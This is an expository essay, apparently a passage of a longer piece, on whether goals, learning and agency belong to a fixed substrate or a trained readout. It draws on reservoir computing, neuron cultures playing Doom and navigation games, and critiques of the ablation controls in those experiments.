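# Locating the Goal-Directed Agent in Systems with a Fixed Substrate and a Trained Readout

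## Fixed substrates, trained readouts and the question of who acts

Many systems that act on the world combine two parts. The first, the substrate, responds to signals, and engineers leave it mostly as it is. It may be living neurons in a dish, a human brain, a network with random connections, or a language model after its training has ended. The second, the readout, turns those responses into moves or commands, and engineers train it or write it for that purpose. When the combined system pursues a goal, such as reaching a target or winning a game, it is often unclear whether the goal and the agency belong to either part, to the whole, or to the process that trained it.

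A video that the Australian company Cortical Labs posted in February 2026 shows how hard it can be to locate the agent. In it, about 200,000 human neurons on a chip steered the main character of the 1993 shooting game Doom. A program sent the neurons electrical pulses based on the state of the game rather than the picture on the screen, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (software that adjusts a program to raise a score) kept changing that program during play. Other software turned the neurons' firing into moves.

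Observers disagree about who was playing. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* says that the character was clumsy and died often, but "the neurons were playing nonetheless". Cognitive Wonderland's *Did Brain Cells on a Chip Really Learn to Play Doom?* suggests that the algorithm was the player and the neurons were its "crappy non-deterministic controller". Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, thinks it unproven that the neurons contribute to the play. The programmer Sean Cole, writing as SeanCole02 in *doom-neuron*, the project's public code repository, says that the neurons are doing the learning. Experiments can settle the factual part of this dispute, but people who agree on how the system works and what the results are could still disagree about which part to call the player.

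### The general form

The systems in question all fit one formula:

action = readout(substrate(encoder(world)))

The encoder turns the state of the world into input for the substrate, the part whose workings are fixed or change little during training. The readout turns the substrate's states into outputs or actions. A readout for neural signals is usually called a decoder. The encoder, substrate and readout together make up the composite.

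*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cortical Labs and Honda Research Institute Europe, describes living neurons with almost the same formula, y = d(b(e(x))), where e encodes, d decodes and b is whatever the biology does in between. The study then adds feedback in which a score for the output sets a further round of stimulation. That stimulation alters b, so the same input can produce a different response later. The neurons' parameters at the next step are g(r(score); θ), where θ stands for the present parameters, r turns the score into stimulation, and g is the neurons' own way of adapting, for which nobody writes a formula.

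The states and parameters of a composite change at different speeds. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes the environment's state and the agent's internal state, which change at every step, from the parameters of the agent's decision rule, which a learning algorithm may update more slowly. In a composite, one also has to ask what those parameters belong to.

An outside search may change an encoder's settings only between trials, as in the study by Zhou and colleagues, or an algorithm may adjust them throughout, as in the Doom project. The weights in a substrate of random connections never change, but living neurons have plasticity, meaning that their history lastingly changes how they respond. Experimenters cannot simply switch plasticity off; the equations of Zhou and colleagues allow for cells that adapt without any outside input.

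The readout and the substrate can change at different times. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026) first stimulated neurons without feedback and trained a decoder on their responses. It then kept the decoder fixed and sent reward and punishment signals only to the cells, with the aim of getting them to adapt to the decoder. "Fixed" therefore always means fixed over some period. A language model's weights, for example, stay the same while it books a flight, though they changed a great deal during the preceding months of training.

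### Five systems that fit it

A reservoir computer consists of an untrained network, called the reservoir, and a simple trained readout. At step n the state of the reservoir is x(n) = f(W_in u(n) + W x(n−1)), where u(n) is the input, f is a fixed nonlinear function, and W_in and W are fixed weights. The output is y(n) = W_out x(n). Training sets only W_out, often by linear regression (Tanaka, Yamane and colleagues, 2018, *Recent Advances in Physical Reservoir Computing*). Since nothing inside the reservoir has to adapt, engineers can replace the simulated network with a physical system, such as an electronic circuit, a laser with feedback or a mechanical body.

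A neural culture on electrodes is a population of living neurons grown over an array of contacts that can stimulate the cells and record their activity. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) describes the best-known case, in which Brett Kagan and colleagues connected human cortical neurons to the arcade game Pong. Stimulation conveyed the state of the game, a decoder turned the neurons' activity into paddle movements, and the culture received structured feedback on the result. *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Cortical Labs had neurons directing a robot dog towards a target on a simple map.

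A brain–computer interface records signals from a person's brain through electrodes inside the skull or on the scalp. A decoder turns these signals into speech or into the movement of a cursor or robot arm. Engineers commonly train the decoder on recordings made while the person attempts or imagines known movements. Afterwards the person watches the cursor and corrects for its errors, so the brain adapts to the decoder too.

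A probe is a readout used to find out what information a substrate's internal states contain, without driving any action. Researchers freeze a trained network, record its internal activity over many inputs, and train a small classifier to tell from that activity whether, for instance, the input sentence was true. The classifier's output goes to the researchers and does not affect the network.

An "AI agent" is usually a language model in a scaffold. The model takes in text and produces more text. The scaffold is the software around it that builds its prompts, keeps its memory, runs its tools and decides when to stop. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a cycle that starts when a user states a goal. The scaffold writes a prompt containing that goal, descriptions of the available tools and the results so far. The model then writes some reasoning and requests an action. The scaffold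 parses the request, runs the tool and puts the result into the next prompt. This repeats until a stopping condition is met. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

### Where the comparison is loose

A scaffold does far more than a readout. It encodes the input by writing the prompt, and it stores information between calls, since the model's weights retain nothing from one call to the next. Programmers also write much of it by hand. In a reservoir computer, training changes only the readout, whereas in a language-model agent, training has shaped the substrate and the software around it may not have been trained at all. Crediting the trained part with the agency therefore places the agent in the readout of a reservoir computer but in the substrate of a language-model agent.

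A probe can reveal that a network carries some information, but the probe itself does not act, so it has no behaviour from which anyone could infer a goal.

A person using a brain–computer interface has goals, such as getting a drink of water, that don't depend on the decoder. There is no comparable starting point for a neural culture, and Kagan, who helped build these systems, discourages looking for one. In an interview with Scientific American, Kagan compared asking whether the cells like Doom to asking whether a computer likes its learning algorithm's reward function.

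### Four questions

"Who is playing?" runs together at least four questions:

- Competence: which part does the work that good action requires, such as telling situations apart or remembering what came before?
- Learning: which part changed when performance improved?
- Goal: what determined which outcomes count as success?
- Agent: what, if anything, is the thing that pursues the goal?

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others, as the navigation experiment of Zhou and colleagues shows. Their simulated creature moved about a six-by-six grid in search of food. An "odour" signal took one of three values, depending on whether the smell was strongest ahead, to the left, or to the right or behind. Software translated the value into the frequency of electrical pulses. Three regions of the culture stood for three actions (go forward, turn left, turn right), and the region whose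 firing rose furthest above its usual level decided the move. Reaching food raised the score and hitting a barrier lowered it. After a rewarded step the culture received regular bursts of stimulation, and after any other step, random pulses.

The experimenters could locate the learning fairly clearly because they froze the encoder, the decoder and the feedback rule during each trial, so any change in behaviour within a trial had to come from the cells. In the best configurations, actions increasingly agreed with the odour signal over five episodes. The trend was close to flat when the team ran the system on culture medium without neurons, and again when they shuffled which region stood for which action. Over a longer period, however, the encoder outside the dish had also improved. A search program tried 1,296 encoder settings, over more than 4,000 hours of interaction, to find 12 that gave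 consistent learning.

Competence is divided between the encoder and the cells. The encoder did most of the perceptual processing by reducing the world to a three-way signal about where to turn. The cells then had to carry activity from the place of stimulation to the right region for action. They did so only under some settings, and under the worst ones the agreement between signal and action fell over time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the computational potential of living neurons depends on the interface as well as on the neurons, and their data support this.

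The goal came from the designers, who chose the score and define reinforcing feedback as feedback that encourages outcomes favourable from the designer's point of view. If they had counted collisions as gains, the same dish would have received its regular bursts for running into walls. How a culture comes to behave in line with such a score is not well understood. In Smithsonian magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip*, the computer scientist Steve Furber says of the Doom cells that nobody knows how they know what is expected of them.

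The paper uses "agent" sometimes for the creature on the grid and sometimes for the culture. The word could also refer to the whole composite, or be stretched to include the search program that tuned the encoder. The other three answers (mainly the cells, the cells and the encoder together, the designers) do not determine which of these is the agent. That requires a definition of an agent. For example, *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are roughly systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

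### Policy, reward, closed loop and intervention

A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the chance of each action, for every input. "Turn the heating on below 19 degrees" is a policy. In a composite, the policy from world to action runs through the encoder, the substrate and the readout, and it may be impossible to find in any one of them.

A reward is a number that scores what happened, and reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward. *Reinforcement Learning* describes two different sources for this number. In its opening diagram, the agent computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with an internal goal. A few pages later, in the definition of a Markov decision process (the standard model, in which the agent observes the full state of its environment), the environment sends out the reward. The choice between them hardly affects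 the calculation of a good policy, but it matters a good deal when locating the goal, and the mathematics does not determine which to choose.

In a closed loop, a system's outputs change its later inputs. Playing Doom forms a closed loop because turning left changes what comes into view. The digit experiment does too, but more narrowly, because the culture's response affects the feedback it receives but not which digit comes next. A probe normally involves no such loop.

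A causal intervention means setting one part of a system from outside, leaving the rest alone, and seeing what follows. If a region of the culture fires whenever the creature turns, the firing may cause the turn, or the same stimulation may cause both. Observation alone cannot distinguish these cases, but an experimenter can by forcing the region to fire or silencing it. Ablation is an intervention that removes a component or its signal, or replaces it with noise, to see what depended on it, as in the run without neurons.

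### The two-lamp example

Real cultures and language models are too complicated for testing definitions of agency line by line, but a system with two lamps is small enough to write out in full.

In each round one lamp lights, left or right, with equal probability and regardless of earlier rounds. The encoder signals to the substrate which lamp lit. The substrate always gives response 1 for the left lamp and response 2 for the right lamp. The readout, which has no direct access to the lamps, turns this response into a move, left or right. A move that matches the lamp scores 1, and any other move scores 0.

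| Lamp | Substrate's response | Reward for moving left | Reward for moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A deterministic readout can follow only four rules: always move left, always move right, move left after response 1 and right after response 2, or the reverse. The readout may also choose at random, with one probability of moving left after response 1 and another after response 2.

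This is a contextual bandit problem. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) describes each round of such a problem as a context, an action and a reward. Here the context is the lamp. The move does not affect which lamp lights next, so one round can influence another only if some part of the composite receives the reward and changes because of it. The set-up does not specify whether any part does, or how the readout got its rule, which a programmer may have written or a learning algorithm may have found from the rewards.

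## What a fixed substrate contributes

In the two-lamp example, the readout can score on every round only because the substrate responds differently to the two lamps. If the substrate gave response 1 to both, no readout could average more than one half. A substrate can therefore greatly affect performance even though it is fixed. Reservoir computing is useful for studying this contribution because engineers deliberately leave the substrate untrained.

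### Training only the readout

To build a reservoir computer, an engineer first feeds a sequence of inputs into the reservoir and records its state x(n) at every step. Each state is a list of numbers, such as the activity of each unit. The engineer then looks for output weights that turn the recorded states into the desired outputs. A common method, ridge regression, finds them in a single calculation:

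W_out = Y Xᵀ (X Xᵀ + λI)⁻¹

X has one column for each recorded state and Y has one column for each desired output. I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. These weights minimise the total squared error plus λ times the sum of the squared weights. The second term penalises large weights, which tend to fit noise in the recordings.

The desired outputs enter this formula only through Y. The states in X depend only on the input and the reservoir, so they would be the same for any task. An engineer can therefore record the states once and fit several readouts to them, each for a different purpose.

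In a good reservoir, the effect of the starting state dies out over time, which Tanaka and colleagues describe as the echo state property. The closely related property of fading memory means that input sequences that are similar in the recent past lead to similar outputs, however much they differed long ago. A reservoir also needs separation, which means that input histories that call for different outputs must leave it in different states.

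A reservoir with a single unit illustrates all three. Let x(n) = ½x(n−1) + u(n), where each input u(n) is 0 or 1. If two copies start in different states and receive the same inputs, the difference between them halves at every step and is below a thousandth of its original size after ten steps. The effect of any single input on the state shrinks at the same rate. Two different input sequences of the same length always lead from the same starting state to different final states, so a perfect measurement of x would reveal the whole sequence. Real measurements contain noise, which obscures the oldest inputs first.

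Reservoir computers are also provably universal, meaning that with a sufficiently varied supply of fading-memory components and a flexible enough readout, they can approximate any fading-memory transformation whose rule stays the same over time. But the proofs assume that engineers can choose the components freely, and a particular dish or circuit may be much more limited.

### The XOR example

The XOR of two bits, x1 and x2, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A linear readout that computes w1·x1 + w2·x2 and outputs 1 when the sum is above some threshold cannot compute XOR for any choice of weights. The sums for (0,0) and (1,1) add up to w1 + w2, and so do the sums for (0,1) and (1,0). XOR requires the first two sums to be at or below the threshold and the other two to be above it. The first pair would then have a smaller total than the second, but both totals are w1 + w2.

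Now suppose the substrate supplies the product x1·x2 as well as the two bits. A linear readout can then compute XOR exactly, and with other weights on the same three signals, it can compute AND or OR.

| x1 | x2 | x1·x2 | XOR = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 | AND = x1·x2 | OR = x1 + x2 − x1·x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

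With a constant term added, the readout can produce all sixteen functions of two bits. The substrate makes XOR possible, and the readout selects it from the sixteen.

Networks not designed for multiplication can supply such products. *Computational Aspects of Feedback in Neural Circuits* (Maass, Joshi and Sontag, 2007) simulated 600 neurons with largely random connections and fed them several streams of pulses. A linear readout learned to output the product of two streams' firing rates quite accurately, because the neurons' responses already included nonlinear combinations of the inputs.

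### Limits on what a readout can do

A readout that receives only the substrate's state cannot recover information that the state has lost. Suppose the substrate in the two-lamp example gives the wrong response in a random tenth of rounds. The best possible readout then averages 0.9, regardless of training.

There is also a limit on how many different functions a linear readout can extract. For a target function z of the past inputs, define the substrate's capacity as

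C(z) = 1 − (smallest mean squared error of any linear readout) / (mean square of z)

Capacity ranges from 0, when the state does not help reconstruct the target, to 1, when the reconstruction is perfect. Targets are orthogonal if the product of any two of them averages zero over the inputs. If the inputs are independent random draws, the capacities for a set of orthogonal targets sum to at most N, the number of state variables available to the readout.

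A linear readout can produce only signals in the space spanned by the substrate's N state variables, and C(z) is the share of the target z's squared length that lies in that space. For mutually orthogonal targets, these shares add up to at most the dimension of that space. The total over a complete set of such targets equals N when the substrate has fading memory and none of its state variables is a linear combination of the others.

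XOR fits this scheme neatly if the bits take the values −1 and +1. Then s1, s2 and s1·s2 are orthogonal, and XOR is −s1·s2. A substrate that supplies only s1 and s2 has a capacity of 1 for each and 0 for their product, a total of 2. Adding the product as a third variable raises the total to 3.

Two noiseless fading-memory systems with the same number of independent variables have the same total capacity, whether they consist of neurons or chemicals. They differ in how much of that capacity goes to remembering inputs and how much to combining them nonlinearly. Noise reduces the usable capacity.

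The encoder can distort this accounting. If it had already multiplied the two bits, a substrate that only passed signals along would appear to have computed the product. *A refined information processing capacity metric allows an in-depth analysis* gives a method for removing the encoder's share, which leaves a lower bound on what the substrate contributes. This correction matters for systems like the food-seeking creature of Zhou and colleagues, whose encoder reduced the world to a three-way signal before the substrate received it.

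### A bucket of water

In 2003, Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka used water as a reservoir. They placed a transparent tank on an overhead projector and vibrated the water with four LEGO motors. A camera recorded the ripples, and a perceptron (a simple linear classifier) learned to classify the images. Interference between the waves gave the perceptron nonlinear combinations of the inputs.

The system solved XOR, though its builders compared using 700 extra dimensions for this to using "a machete to garnish canapes" (Heil, 2021). They then converted recordings of one person saying "zero" and "one", twenty times each, into motor frequencies. The perceptron classified about 99% of its training examples correctly from the ripples, compared with 75% from the raw input. The ripples clearly made the examples easier to separate, but a linear classifier with many features and few examples can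 fit almost any labels, so these scores don't show how well the system would handle new recordings. The Conversation's *Researchers built an analogue computer that uses water waves* describes a later water-based device for a harder task, forecasting chaotic sequences.

The water's ripples do not favour one answer over the other. If the experimenters had swapped the labels, the same ripples would have served the opposite classification. One could connect the output to a robot that approaches anyone who says "zero", or to one that flees, without changing what the water does. A substrate can therefore supply much of a system's competence without having any goal.

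Someone who attributes goals to neurons can accept all of this. Neurons are plastic, so feedback might change them in a way that favours some outcomes, whereas water just settles again. But the case for such goals then has to rest on those changes rather than on how useful the neurons are to a readout.

### Living neurons as reservoirs

In *Neuro-Inspired Visual Pattern Recognition via Biological Reservoir Computing*, Ciampi, Iannello and colleagues (2026) grew mouse cortical neurons on a chip with 4,096 electrodes. They delivered each image as a pattern of electrical pulses, counted the spikes that followed elsewhere on the chip, and trained a linear classifier on the counts. In *Biological neurons act as generalization filters in reservoir computing*, Sumi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2022) grew rat cortical neurons in four connected squares, stimulated them with patterned light, and recorded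 their activity with a fluorescent indicator. In *Computing with Living Neurons*, Kim, Dou and colleagues (2026) stimulated mouse motor neurons with flashes of light and recorded their activity with 128 electrodes.

| Study | Task | Accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciampi and colleagues | Four single points | 98% | 25% |
| Ciampi and colleagues | Four overlapping bars | 92% | 25% |
| Ciampi and colleagues | Ten digits in the style of a digital clock | about 71% | about 10% |
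| Ciampi and colleagues | Ten handwritten digits | 33–37% | about 10% |
| Sumi and colleagues | Three spatial patterns | about 75% | about 33% |
| Sumi and colleagues | Spoken "zero" and "one" | 82.5% | 50% |
| Kim and colleagues | One to ten flashes within a second | about 80% for the best type of culture | 10% |

In all three studies, the experimenters trained only the readout. *From Neural Activity to Computation* (Iannello, Ciampi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by Ciampi's group, notes that cultures can serve as reservoirs even if one ignores plasticity and learning.

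The accuracies show that the cultures passed on information about their inputs, but not that they made the tasks easier. A linear classifier with direct access to the ten clock-style patterns would make no mistakes, since it could pick the pattern that best matches the input. Sending the patterns through the culture reduced accuracy to about 71%. Ciampi and colleagues found that this readout did best when it used only the first 5 milliseconds of the response, roughly the time of a single synaptic transmission. Including later activity, when signals circulate through the network, lowered the accuracy, so the circulation that is supposed to make a reservoir powerful seems to have contributed little here.

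Sumi and colleagues have better evidence that the cells contribute, because they also tried the task without them. They trained a linear decoder to tell "zero" from "one" in recordings of a speaker of one gender and tested it on a speaker of the other. The decoder was 64% accurate when it used the neurons' responses, but fell to chance when it used the light patterns directly.

The neurons did this even though they made the signals harder to tell apart overall. Before the signals entered the culture, those from different classes were on average about nine times as far apart as those from the same class, but afterwards they were only 1.2 times as far apart. The culture apparently blurred details of the voice while preserving some of the difference between the words. An accuracy of 64% on a two-way choice is modest, and individual cultures ranged from 17% to 100% on the simpler task with one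 speaker. Even so, the cells provided a kind of generalisation that the linear decoder could not achieve alone.

Living reservoirs also drift. Ciampi and colleagues trained a readout for the clock-style digits on one day's recordings and then left it unchanged. Its accuracy was 46% on the second day of testing and 37% on the third. New readouts trained on each of those days reached 73% and 69%, so the responses still carried the information, but the old weights no longer fitted them. Some of the gap may arise because the old readout had to serve three replicate cultures at once, while each new one served a single recording session. Kim and colleagues observed a failure that looks more serious. After about four hours, the responses to different inputs collapsed into overlapping clusters, and retraining cannot separate responses that truly overlap.

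### The knowledge transplant

Kim and colleagues also moved a trained readout from one culture to another, calling this a "knowledge transplant". They chose an "expert" and a "student" culture with similar spontaneous activity, and kept the rhythm of both steady with a faint pulsing light. They trained a readout for the expert on thousands of inputs, then gave the student a few inputs and recorded its responses. They used these to calculate a transformation T that maps the student's responses onto the expert's. They set the student's first readout to W_s = T⁻¹W_e, where W_e is the expert's readout, and refined it with further training on the student's own data.

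The same can happen with two lamps. Suppose one substrate gives response 1 for the left lamp and another gives response 2. A readout that works for the first substrate will fail on the second, but swapping the response labels in the readout fixes it without changing either substrate.

Transplanting the readout cut learning time by about 80%. Within ten minutes, transplanted readouts passed the peak accuracy of readouts trained from scratch on the same student cultures, and after an hour they were about 20% ahead.

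The researchers transferred a set of output weights, re-expressed to suit the new culture. They moved no cells and did not try to reproduce the expert's connections in the student. In this system, what was learned from the labelled examples was therefore in the readout, even though the names "expert" and "student" suggest that it was in the cultures. The weights were useful only with a culture whose responses had the right structure, and T supplied the match. This match mattered more than which cells were used. Ciampi and colleagues' unchanged readout did badly on later recordings from the same line of cultures, while an adjusted readout did well on cells that were new to it.

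Kim and colleagues gave the cells no feedback about right and wrong answers, so the cells had no way to learn the task. The experiment therefore does not show that neurons cannot store what they learn. Experiments that do give cells such feedback should be considered separately.

### Feeding the output back

So far the readout has had no effect on the substrate. The division of labour becomes less clear once the output returns as an input through a set of feedback weights, W_fb:

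x(n) = f(W_in u(n) + W x(n−1) + W_fb y(n−1))

Since y(n−1) = W_out x(n−1), this is the same as

x(n) = f(W_in u(n) + (W + W_fb W_out) x(n−1))

The reservoir now behaves as though its internal connections were W + W_fb W_out, so training W_out alone changes how the whole system evolves. *full-FORCE*, which presents a method for training recurrent networks, points out that this change is limited. With a single output, the added matrix W_fb W_out has rank one (every row is a multiple of the same row), and it cannot vary independently of the output weights.

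Even so, a small change such as feeding the output back into the reservoir can have a large effect on memory. If the one-unit reservoir has output y(n) = w·x(n), and the previous output is added to its input, the equation becomes x(n) = (½ + w)x(n−1) + u(n). With w = 0, the effect of each input still halves at each step, but with w = ½, the unit keeps a running total of its inputs and their effects never fade. The unit has not changed, and a readout weight on its own stores nothing from one step to the next, so the lasting memory comes from the feedback loop.

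Maass and colleagues proved a much more general version of this. Without noise, a large class of fixed systems can, given suitable feedback and readout functions, reproduce the behaviour of any system described by a differential equation of the same order, including equations that simulate a universal computer. With limited noise, fading-memory systems with feedback can still imitate any finite-state machine. In both cases, the functions that determine which machine the system imitates have no memory of their own. In one simulation, the researchers trained eight neurons to fire if the most recent burst had arrived on one input stream and to stay silent if it had arrived on another. These neurons sent their output back into the circuit, which preserved the answer for far longer than the few hundred milliseconds that information otherwise lasts in such circuits. Other readouts could then switch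 calculations depending on the stored answer.

Feedback can also bring order to a chaotic network. Sussillo and Abbott (2009), in *Generating Coherent Patterns of Activity from Chaotic Neural Networks*, began with randomly connected networks whose activity was irregular even without input. Their method, FORCE learning, adjusts the output weights quickly and strongly enough to keep the output close to its target from the start. The network therefore receives nearly the right signal as feedback, and this signal suppresses the chaos. In one example, a network trained to produce a triangle wave kept producing it by itself with its weights held constant, and the activity of its neurons had become periodic too. When the target was a low-amplitude sine wave, the network remained chaotic and learning failed.

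The result of training can even be moved into the substrate. In *Transferring Learning from External to Internal Weights in Echo-State Networks*, Sussillo and Abbott (2012) removed the feedback loop and changed the internal connections to reproduce its effect. If any internal connection may change, replacing W with W + W_fb W_out makes the new system go through exactly the same states as the original. They solved the harder problem of getting nearly the same effect while preserving the network's sparse connections. An observer who saw only the activity and the output could not tell whether training had changed the readout or the substrate.

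A closed loop through the world, as in the Doom game, has a similar effect even if the output isn't wired back to the substrate, because the readout's moves help determine which pulses the neurons receive next. Freezing every connection in the substrate would not remove this influence. A recording of the substrate's activity therefore already reflects the readout's past moves, so an experimenter who wants to know what the substrate contributes during play has to intervene on the parts of the loop.

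## Which part learned? Experiments with living neurons

A part of a composite has learned if its own response to the same input has changed lastingly and the change improves the composite's performance. Suppose the readout in the two-lamp example moves left after response 1 and right after response 2, but the substrate at first gives response 1 to both lamps. The composite then scores in half the rounds. If the substrate starts giving response 2 to the right lamp and keeps doing so, the composite scores every time and the substrate has learned. If instead the substrate responded differently to the two lamps all along, and the readout started with its moves reversed and later corrected them, the readout has learned.

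The words "the same input" matter because neurons in a closed loop may fire differently only because their input has changed. "Lastingly" excludes brief after-effects, such as a neuron being harder to excite just after it has fired. The change also has to improve performance. This excludes the drift that spoiled the readout of Ciampi and colleagues, which went on for days but made performance worse.

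Whether a change helps depends on the other parts. If the readout had its two moves reversed, the substrate's new response to the right lamp would take the score from one half to zero. Nobody can therefore tell from the cells alone whether they have learned a task. (Nor does having learned make a part the agent, which depends on what an agent is.)

### Controls

Ideally, an experimenter would present the same inputs without feedback before and after practice, and compare the responses. Experiments with games mostly use less direct controls.

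| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Silence the substrate's signal | The readout can do the task without the signal | Whether the substrate ever changed |
| Replace the signal with noise | Any busy signal would do as well | Whether the substrate ever changed |
| Freeze the readout | Changes in the readout caused the improvement | Whether the encoder or the substrate caused it |
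| Freeze the encoder | Changes in the encoder caused the improvement | Whether the readout or the substrate caused it |
| Permute the readout (shuffle which response leads to which action) | The responses would suit any other assignment equally well | Whether they suited the real one from the start |
| Remove the cells | The electronics, fluid and software can do it without neurons | Whether the cells learned or only relayed signals |

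People often misread a drop in score after silencing or noise as evidence that the substrate learned. If a two-lamp substrate never changes, an algorithm can still train the readout until it scores every time. Silencing the substrate or replacing its responses with noise then cuts the score to one half, although the substrate has learned nothing. The same could happen with a bucket of water as the substrate, because both ablations show only that the readout depends on the substrate's signal.

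To show that the substrate learned, an experimenter has to freeze both the encoder and the readout. Even then, the cells may have changed because of repeated stimulation rather than feedback about success. Checking this requires comparing them with cells that receive no feedback, or feedback unrelated to their performance.

Permuting the readout is most informative during play. Swapping the two moves in a two-lamp system that scores every time drops the score to zero, and it can recover only if the substrate is still learning. It is easier for researchers to take old recordings and work out which actions they would have produced under a permuted readout, but this cannot show relearning because the cells never experience the new readout.

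### Three moving parts in Doom

In the Doom project, the encoder, the decoder and the cells can all change during play. The encoder chooses the frequency, strength and number of the pulses and which electrodes deliver them. The algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains it. Software cannot calculate how a slightly different pulse would have changed the neurons' firing, so the encoder varies its stimulation at random, and PPO makes the variations that led to more reward more likely.

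The decoder in the video was linear and had zero bias, so it could not favour an action by adding a constant. The project's default settings let PPO train the decoder's weights too.

In the repository's notes, SeanCole02 explains that the decoder is simple because one with a hidden layer "tends to start becoming a policy head", the part of a neural network that picks the actions. The worry is that the software would learn to play and the neurons would contribute little. SeanCole02 adds that random spikes from a simulator may have caused this tendency. Buntz, in an article about the repository, applied the remark to the project's decoder in general, but it refers to the optional version with a hidden layer.

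Cole offers two results as evidence that the cells are learning, without publishing data for either. One is that the system learned nothing when zeros or random numbers replaced the spikes. The result for zeros follows from arithmetic, because a linear decoder without a bias outputs zero when every spike count is zero, whatever its weights. Training therefore could not make one action more likely than another.

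The other result is that reward still rose after Cole froze the encoder. This would rule out the encoder as the only learner, but Cole doesn't say in the notes whether the decoder's weights were also frozen. If PPO was still training them, the system worked like a reservoir computer, and its reward could have risen without any change in the cells. The code has switches for freezing the encoder and the decoder. A run with both frozen, while the neurons still received feedback, would be far more informative, but Cole doesn't report one in the notes.

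Cole also argues that the cells are not static, since the same stimulation produces different spikes at different points in training. That is surely right, but drift also changes how cells respond to the same stimulation.

According to Scientific American, the hybrid of neurons and algorithm outperformed the algorithm alone, which suggested that the cells were contributing to the learning. But a fixed substrate can also improve a system's results, as the XOR example showed. The comparison is therefore evidence about how well the hybrid performs, not about whether the cells learned, and it too would need published data. Neither Cole nor Cortical Labs appears to have published a peer-reviewed paper on the Doom experiment as of early December 2026.

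### 601 episodes without neurons

Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, tried the ablations without any neurons, in 451 episodes on a rented graphics processor and 150 on a laptop. Scores started from a floor of −1,000, and Buntz counted any episode above −600 as a breakthrough. On the graphics processor, 27% of episodes were breakthroughs with the "neuron signal intact", compared with 7% when noise replaced the signal and 8% when the signal was silent. The character never killed anything in any condition, so higher scores mostly meant surviving longer.

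Buntz concluded that the structured signal matters and that the decoder is not simply playing by itself, but stressed that software alone cannot show whether living neurons learn. No neurons were present, however, so the intact signal must also have come from software, presumably the simulator that Cortical Labs provides for developers.

According to Cortical Labs' *CL SDK*, that simulator generates random spikes unless the user supplies a recording. Cortical Labs describes the same default for an early release. Its later *Simulator-Only Components* explains that developers can write a source of spikes that reacts to stimulation, but this is not the default. Buntz mentions neither a recording nor a custom source, and Cole's notes also describe the simulator's spikes as random. Even recorded spikes could not have responded to the game, because they would have happened before it began.

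So the experiment most likely compared silence and two kinds of noise. None of the three could have given the decoder any information about where the enemies were.

The difference between 27% and 7% then needs another explanation, and one possible explanation is the format of the noise. By default, the simulator counts the highest 0.005% of its samples as spikes. At 25,000 samples per second, that is about 1.25 spikes per second on each electrode, so over short intervals the decoder would have received mostly 0s and an occasional 1. The project's noise setting instead supplies numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The same decoder would behave differently with these two inputs, though neither contains any information about the game.

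Luck could also explain the result. The 451 episodes came from only 15 random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a program's chance events), with about ten episodes per seed in each condition. Buntz reports that performance improved rapidly with some seeds and stayed flat with others in every condition. Episodes from the same seed resemble each other, so the experiment produced far fewer than 451 independent results.

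The test is still a useful warning that a large gap between "intact" and "ablated" can apparently arise with no neurons and no information in the signal. On the real device, a fairer noise control would play the culture's own spikes in a shuffled order, preserving how often the cells fire but breaking the link with the game.

### Freezing the encoder and the decoder

Zhou and colleagues' navigation experiment avoids the main problem with the Doom project, because only the cells could change during a trial. It also used 26 cultures, many more than usual. The team first searched for good encoder settings on 16 cultures, with 30 steps of play per trial. They then tested the 64 most promising settings on ten other cultures, four times each, before arriving at the final 12.

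All the electrodes in a central region delivered the same pulses at once, and the three regions whose activity determined the action lay at equal distances around it. With this layout, the culture could play well only if different pulse frequencies produced different patterns of activity across the three regions.

Zhou and colleagues measured agreement, the share of steps on which the culture's action matched the odour signal. Choosing at random would give 33%.

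| Group | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Episode 4 | Episode 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1% of configurations | 39% | 33% | 36% | 39% | 53% |
| Best 10% | 35% | 35% | 36% | 38% | 42% |
| Worst 1% | 21% | 19% | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| No cells | 7% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| Best 1%, decoder shuffled | 32% | 33% | 33% | 32% | 29% |

For the best 1%, the whole net gain came in the last episode. The best 10% improved more steadily but by less.

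The run without cells shows that the electronics and the culture medium do not produce the behaviour by themselves. But its agreement was far below the 33% expected from random choice. With few or no spikes to count, the decoder must have favoured some wrong actions. Even a culture that fired at random would have beaten it easily, so comparison with this control provides little evidence about learning.

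Agreement did not rise under the shuffled decoder, but this does not help explain why it rose under the real one, because the shuffled average must fall whenever real agreement rises. Zhou and colleagues took the recordings of the best configurations, recalculated the actions under the five wrong ways of assigning three regions to three actions, and reported the average in the table. Whichever region fires most, exactly two of the six possible assignments link it to the correct action, so average agreement over all six is always one third. If agreement under the real assignment is a, the average of the five wrong ones is therefore (2 − a)/5. With a = 0.528 in the last episode, this gives 0.294, the figure in the paper.

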